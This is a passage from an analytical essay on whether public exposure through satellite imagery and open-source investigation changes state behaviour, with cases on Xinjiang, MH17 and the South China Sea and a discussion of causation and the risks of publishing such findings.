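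China says everyone in its Xinjiang training program had "graduated" by the end of 2019. Researchers have found that some camps did close or lose their watchtowers, while high-security prisons expanded and courts gave many Uyghurs long sentences. Publicity may have persuaded Beijing to move people from camps with no legal process into formal prisons, or Beijing may have planned the move all along. Either way, a camp's closure does not show that its detainees were freed. Leaked government documents and detainees' testimony appeared in the same years as the satellite images, so nobody can tell how much of China's response was due to the images.

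### MH17: convictions abroad, denial at home

On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people on board. Bellingcat used photographs and videos posted online to trace the Buk missile launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. In 2018 a Dutch-led international team of police and prosecutors reached the same conclusion.

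In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder over the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. It sentenced them to life in prison in their absence and acquitted a fourth man. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down the aircraft.

Open sources helped the prosecutors, who also relied on intercepted telephone calls, witnesses and forensic work that no outside group could have done alone. Russia still denies responsibility. It vetoed a UN tribunal in 2015, and it does not extradite its citizens. A Russian court imprisoned one of the convicted men, Igor Girkin, in 2024, but for extremism after he criticized how Moscow was conducting its war in Ukraine.

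Russia also learned from the exposure. In 2019 it banned soldiers from carrying smartphones on duty and from posting about their service. MH17 was only one reason. Soldiers' photographs had also revealed deployments in Ukraine and Syria that Moscow denied or played down. The ban removed some of the evidence that Bellingcat had used, but large operations are usually hard to hide completely, and civilian videos still exposed the build-up in 2021.

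### The Philippines: publicity without a secret

The Philippine campaign differs from the others because the government running it is the victim of the acts it exposes. China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters where an international tribunal ruled in 2016 that the Philippines has rights. Since early 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard has filmed Chinese ships blocking, ramming and firing water cannon at Philippine vessels. It releases the footage quickly and often takes journalists along.

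Public exposure has not stopped China from confronting Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards with knives and axes confronted Philippine sailors at Second Thomas Shoal, and one of the Filipinos lost a thumb. In August 2025, a Philippine crew filmed a Chinese navy ship and a Chinese coast guard ship colliding with each other while chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal. China publishes its own videos and blames the Philippines.

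Exposure is a weak deterrent in the South China Sea because China wants others to see its patrols, which it presents as ordinary law enforcement in its own waters. Publicity can still reveal how violent the encounters are, and it may be better at winning support for the Philippines than at deterring China. The United States has repeatedly confirmed that its defense treaty covers the Philippine Coast Guard, and Japan signed an agreement with the Philippines in July 2024 that allows each country's forces to visit the other. But both governments already had strong reasons to oppose China at sea, and the Philippines under President Marcos had moved closer to them on other matters.

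That July, the Philippines and China also reached a provisional arrangement for supplying the Philippine outpost at Second Thomas Shoal. The publicity campaign may not have caused it, because the arrangement followed a serious injury and private talks, and both sides had good reason to avoid a death that might have triggered the Philippines' defense treaty with the United States.

### Why cause is hard to establish

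Carnegie and Carson's study suggests that the US government tends to publicize a state's program when it expects publicity to work, or at least to do little harm. The government expected six of the eight states whose programs it publicized to give in. The success rate of official disclosures therefore overstates what disclosure would do in an average case.

Private analysts choose cases partly by which images they can get. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Forensic and Counter Forensic Approaches to International Law* (2025) argues that a few companies and states control access to images of Gaza and so shape what the world can see there, and when. The New Republic similarly says that Maxar, now Vantor, was not neutral, though it credits the company's images with countering Russian disinformation before the invasion of Ukraine.

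The most important governments may also already know what is made public. If American officials knew about a site and were pressing the state in private, a change after publication could result from that pressure. Conversely, a state might ignore a newspaper story because it had already adjusted to being discovered months earlier, when a foreign diplomat raised the matter, so its inaction would not show that discovery had no effect.

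The state may even want analysts to find the site. Good Authority notes that some observers wondered this about China's silos, since a shell game, in which missiles are hidden among many silos, works only if the enemy knows about the silos. If that was Beijing's plan, the exposure gave it what it wanted, and continued construction afterward does not mean that the exposure failed.

Researchers could not ethically choose at random which atrocities to publicize, but they might find places where exposure differed by accident. For example, cloud can delay images of one village and not another. Researchers could also compare places just inside and just outside the boundary of the 2026 imagery restrictions, although the fighting probably differed on each side. Such studies would still need a measure of violence that does not depend on publicity, such as the satellite damage records that Sticher,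 Bara and colleagues recommend.

### The harms claimed for exposure

Critics say that publishing an analyst's methods teaches states what to hide. The Russian phone ban is the best evidence for this. Some signatures are still hard to remove, such as a large data center's cooling equipment. If analysts kept their methods secret, other people could not check their findings, and the accused state could dismiss the findings more easily.

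The need to hide can also have a benefit. Good Authority suggests that governments might give up some covert operations that they expect commercial satellites to detect. Nobody can show how often this happens, because an operation that never takes place leaves nothing to photograph.

Exposure might also force leaders into a confrontation they would rather avoid. Austin Carson argues in his book *Secret Wars* that governments sometimes conceal a rival's covert activity to keep a war limited (discussed in E-International Relations, *Austin Carson*, 2019). Each side can then respond privately without its own public demanding more. Good Authority applies this argument to the silos, suggesting that Washington may have stayed silent partly to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher line on China.

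This is a serious concern in a crisis between nuclear powers, when a few days without publicity can be valuable, but it is less convincing as a general objection to exposure. In Sudan, analysts published strong evidence of atrocities for 18 months, and a film star publicized it, but they could not get governments to act. Leaders seem most likely to feel forced to act when the public already sees the other country as a threat.

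The risk of helping attackers depends on what details analysts publish. The Satellite Sentinel Project at first released its reports at about 7 a.m. East Africa time to warn civilians in danger early in the day. But Raymond and colleagues acknowledge that armed groups could read the reports too. A map of where civilians had gathered might guide attackers as well as aid workers.

Automated analysis increases this risk, because software could follow troops or refugees across a whole country. In *Toward the remote monitoring of armed conflicts* (2023), Sticher, Wegner and Pfeifle found that there was almost no public research on detecting troop movements and weapons, partly because armies could use the results. Sticher, Bara and colleagues (2026) advise against public research on automating such detection and concentrate instead on damage to buildings and land.

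That division is sensible for research on active wars. A record of burned houses can serve a court while giving an attacker little help, but it comes too late to protect the people who lived in them. The Sentinel analysts could warn of an attack in Blue Nile only because they were tracking the army that was about to carry it out.
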